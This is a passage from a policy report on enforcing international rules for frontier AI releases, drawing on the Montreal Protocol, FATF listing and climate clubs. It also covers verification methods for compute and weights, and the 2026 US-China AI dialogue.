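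When the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals, poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. They planned $160 million for the first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer members also had ten extra years to meet the limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The fund has spent more than $4 billion.

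The treaty had some advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. The United States would have benefited from cutting its own use even if nobody else had. These advantages make it hard to tell how much the trade restrictions achieved, especially since so many countries joined that members rarely had to use them.

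The members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a banned solvent. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. The import ban in the proposal for an International AI Organization would face the same difficulty.

### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, relies on private banks for much of its enforcement. Assessors examine a country's laws against money laundering and how well it applies them. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and agrees a plan of reforms with each. It puts the worst on a "black list". Banks then check customers from listed countries more carefully or refuse them, because they fear fines from their own regulators.

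The International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The estimate may be too high if investors were already leaving for reasons the study did not capture. A 2017 study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no clear effect of blacklisting on capital flows.

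Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022 and came off after completing two reform plans. North Korea has been on the black list for more than a decade without changing course, because it has few normal banking ties left to lose. Powerful states are harder to list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but repeatedly declined to put Russia on either list.

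An AI watchlist would name governments that do not control dangerous releases. Cloud companies, investors and insurers would then check developers from those countries more carefully. This might push a country to comply if it wants foreign companies to build data centres there. It would put less pressure on a country with its own chips, money and customers, and China already has a good deal of all three.

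### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He preferred this to a tax on the carbon in each product because it is much easier to administer.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a computer model with 15 regions, each of which joined only if that served its own interests. Hardly any joined without a tariff, and a more demanding rule needed a larger penalty. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of a few per cent brought in most or all of the regions. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest he considered, fell well short of full participation.

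A climate club with tariffs has not been tried in practice. The G7 launched a Climate Club in December 2022 but left out the tariffs, which made the club effective in the model. The simulation leaves out retaliation, and a large country facing a new tariff might well respond with its own.

Customs officers could apply a uniform tariff without knowing which products a forbidden AI model had helped to make. The tariff would suit a modest rule, such as compulsory testing before publication, better than a ban on publishing frontier weights, which would cost open-weight companies much more. It would also have to be separate from existing trade disputes, because if China expected American tariffs whatever it did about AI, they would give it no reason to comply.

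### What an AI club could offer

The three arrangements suggest rather different bargains for AI:

| Model | What it withholds or offers | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the chemicals, and money for substitutes | Chips and cloud computing, and help with testing |
| FATF | Easy access to banks | Investment, insurance and cloud contracts |
| Climate club | Trade without the extra tariff | The same, for countries that control releases |

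The United States could also restrict access to its market. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that every model sold there, open or closed, should have to meet American safety rules. He says that when the government leaves open models out of its reviews, it gives up an incentive for China to cooperate. That incentive would be weaker for a company that earns little in the United States.

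Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so access to AI matters more to them than punishment. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a binding rule that covers only extreme dangers, such as loss of control and biological or cyber attacks. In return, countries would get help adapting open models and sharing regional computing centres. He models the bargain on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accepted restrictions in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept their promises, so Stauffacher wants the benefits to be funded and to arrive early.

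A benefit helps enforcement only if the club can take it back. In the earlier example, a state that broke the rule gained 10 and lost benefits of 4 a year, for a total loss of 16. If the other members catch half of all breaches, the expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain of 10, so the rule fails. If the club also offers computing worth 2 a year, the total loss rises to 24 and the expected loss to 12, so the rule holds. Rented computing and access to closed models can serve this purpose, but published weights can't, because a member that leaves the club keeps them.

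Stauffacher would apply the rule to models that exceed a training compute threshold, set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and that also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. By October 2026, no known Chinese release had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule requiring both conditions could therefore have covered some American models but no known Chinese releases, and Washington would be unlikely to accept that.

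### Checking that everyone complies

The most thorough study of how states could check one another is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It deals with training and use that take thousands of chips several months, and leaves out anything smaller. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

1. The developer really did the work it declared.
2. The resulting model, data and code meet the rule, for example by passing a required test.
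3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations on each of the first three checks but only 30 per cent on the fourth, the system as a whole would catch about 30 per cent.

The methods are at very different stages:

| What needs checking | Method | Status |
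|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Download the model and test it | In use |
| Tests before publication | Run them on hardware that keeps both sides' secrets | Piloted, but probably open to hacking |
| Declared training runs | Repeat random parts of the run | Proposal with unsolved problems |
| Use of known chips | Inspections, interviews and protected whistleblowers | Used in other fields, and could start fairly soon |
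| Use of known chips | Network taps, power sensors and secure meters inside chips | Mostly designs |
| Hidden data centres | Satellite images, sales records and spying | Works fairly well for large sites |

**Training runs.** To let others check a training run, the developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrived at the next saved copy. If a tenth of the intervals were false and the inspectors repeated 20, they would find at least one false interval with probability

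1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88 per cent

Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might design code or data to fool such partial checks, and that researchers still have to develop tests for this. The inspectors would also need a secure cluster that neither side could use to steal the other's secrets.

Inspectors could compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A secret training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would use 19 per cent of that, so inspectors might miss it if their measurement could be wrong by 20 per cent.

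More precise equipment is not ready yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track their operations. But Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia built these counters for debugging and that they would be the weakest option against a determined cheat. He rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total.

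A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would station inspectors permanently at declared data centres. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have inspectors review training code as well, because a cheat might experiment on a small secret cluster and then use a large monitored one for the final run.

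Governments could start by checking on exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections in which an auditor directs someone through a data centre to confirm that the chips are there. These inspections, like remote checks on a chip's location, would support export controls now and could give states practice for a later agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes finding hidden data centres as the hardest part. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs about 10 megawatts and cooling equipment that is noticeably large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test on satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it.

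Records of chip ownership can help verify a joint rule, but they have gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. In under six months, 1,000 chips could match the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5. A rule that depended on finding every site with 1,000 chips would therefore be very hard to verify.

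**Published weights.** A rule on releases needs much less of this machinery than a limit on training, because anyone can inspect published weights. Suppose a developer had to give both governments a digital fingerprint of the exact file that passed the tests. Anyone could then calculate the fingerprint of the published file and compare the two. If they differed, or if no fingerprint was on record, the breach would be obvious within hours. The technique is old and takes little computing power, though no AI treaty requires it.

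This would catch a laboratory that published an open-weight model under its own name, but only after the release. To prevent the release, governments would have to test the model beforehand and refuse permission. An anonymous upload would be harder to deal with, because the laboratory could claim that somebody had stolen the file. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report violations, so that a government that didn't report a breach on its own territory would look complicit.

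The ozone treaty shows how useful it is when violations can be detected from other countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although no country had declared new production. A later study of air samples traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

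The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit releases. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue. Because AI is part of the trade talks, negotiators could link it to chips or tariffs, but a trade dispute could also end the AI talks.

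When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports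 that the details of the incident channel were still undecided that day. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives 27 November as the date of the second dialogue. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The exchange of testing methods is the most promising item for a rule on releases. China's Announcement 48 would require an export licence for powerful open models, and the US Commerce Department has shown that it can make a laboratory withdraw a closed one. The two governments could connect these powers without a new international body:

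1. They agree on a few tests for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons.
2. Each requires its own developers to pass them before release.
3. Each tells the other which models passed, and supplies the fingerprints of any weights it allows out.
4. If one side lets a failed model through, the other may suspend something valuable, such as chip licences.

Each government would have to trust the other's test results, but neither would have to inspect the other's laboratories at first. China would also have to give up its promise of nearly automatic licences for models that failed the tests. The United States would need clearer powers, since its rules exempt published material and the legal basis for the June letters was disputed.

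Such a rule would cover closed and open-weight laboratories in both countries. It would affect scattered contributors only through the weights those laboratories publish.

### Does rivalry rule this out?

Whether the two governments could keep such a bargain depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose each can restrain its developers or let them publish anything. If both restrain them, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets *r*.

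If *r* is 4, each government does better by letting its developers publish, whatever the other does. If *r* is 2, each prefers restraint as long as it believes that the other will probably show restraint too. With *q* as the probability it gives to that, restraint is better when

3*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.5

In that second case, verification and regular talks can be enough because they raise *q*. In the first case, they help only if somebody adds a penalty that reduces *r*.

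Those who think rivalry will prevent a rule believe *r* is high. China's open models have won it users and influence around the world. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Limits on open weights would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell access to closed models. Trump opposes global regulation, and Bessent described the US lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

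Washington may also have less to bargain with than it seems. Beijing has already restricted imports of H200 chips, though Bessent thinks China's own chip-making is probably many years behind. Offering to sell more H200s would therefore give Beijing little reason for restraint, and offering better chips would alarm many people in Washington.

The opposing argument is that a published model can hurt the country that released it. A criminal could use Chinese weights to attack a hospital in Shanghai, and a terrorist's virus would spread across borders. Veja reports that both governments worry about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. If they expect such harm, *r* falls, because the government that allows the release suffers too. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against child-abuse networks and scam centres, and thinks narrow technical work on AI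 dangers could also continue despite disputes over chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint rule at a worse time. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty covered the explosions that each side could detect for itself, and states can likewise detect the publication of AI weights for themselves.

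Fear helped produce that treaty, and Baker and colleagues expect a near miss or an attack using AI could have the same effect. A rule agreed after such an attack would come too late to stop the release of the model used in it. The danger now seems great enough to keep the two governments talking, but neither has given up a release because of the talks.

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a rule, other countries could still hold out. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worthwhile because each test it prevented meant less fallout. A capable hold-out would do much more damage to a rule on AI releases, so Washington and Beijing would have to bring in countries such as France before laboratories there could publish models as dangerous as those the rule restricted.
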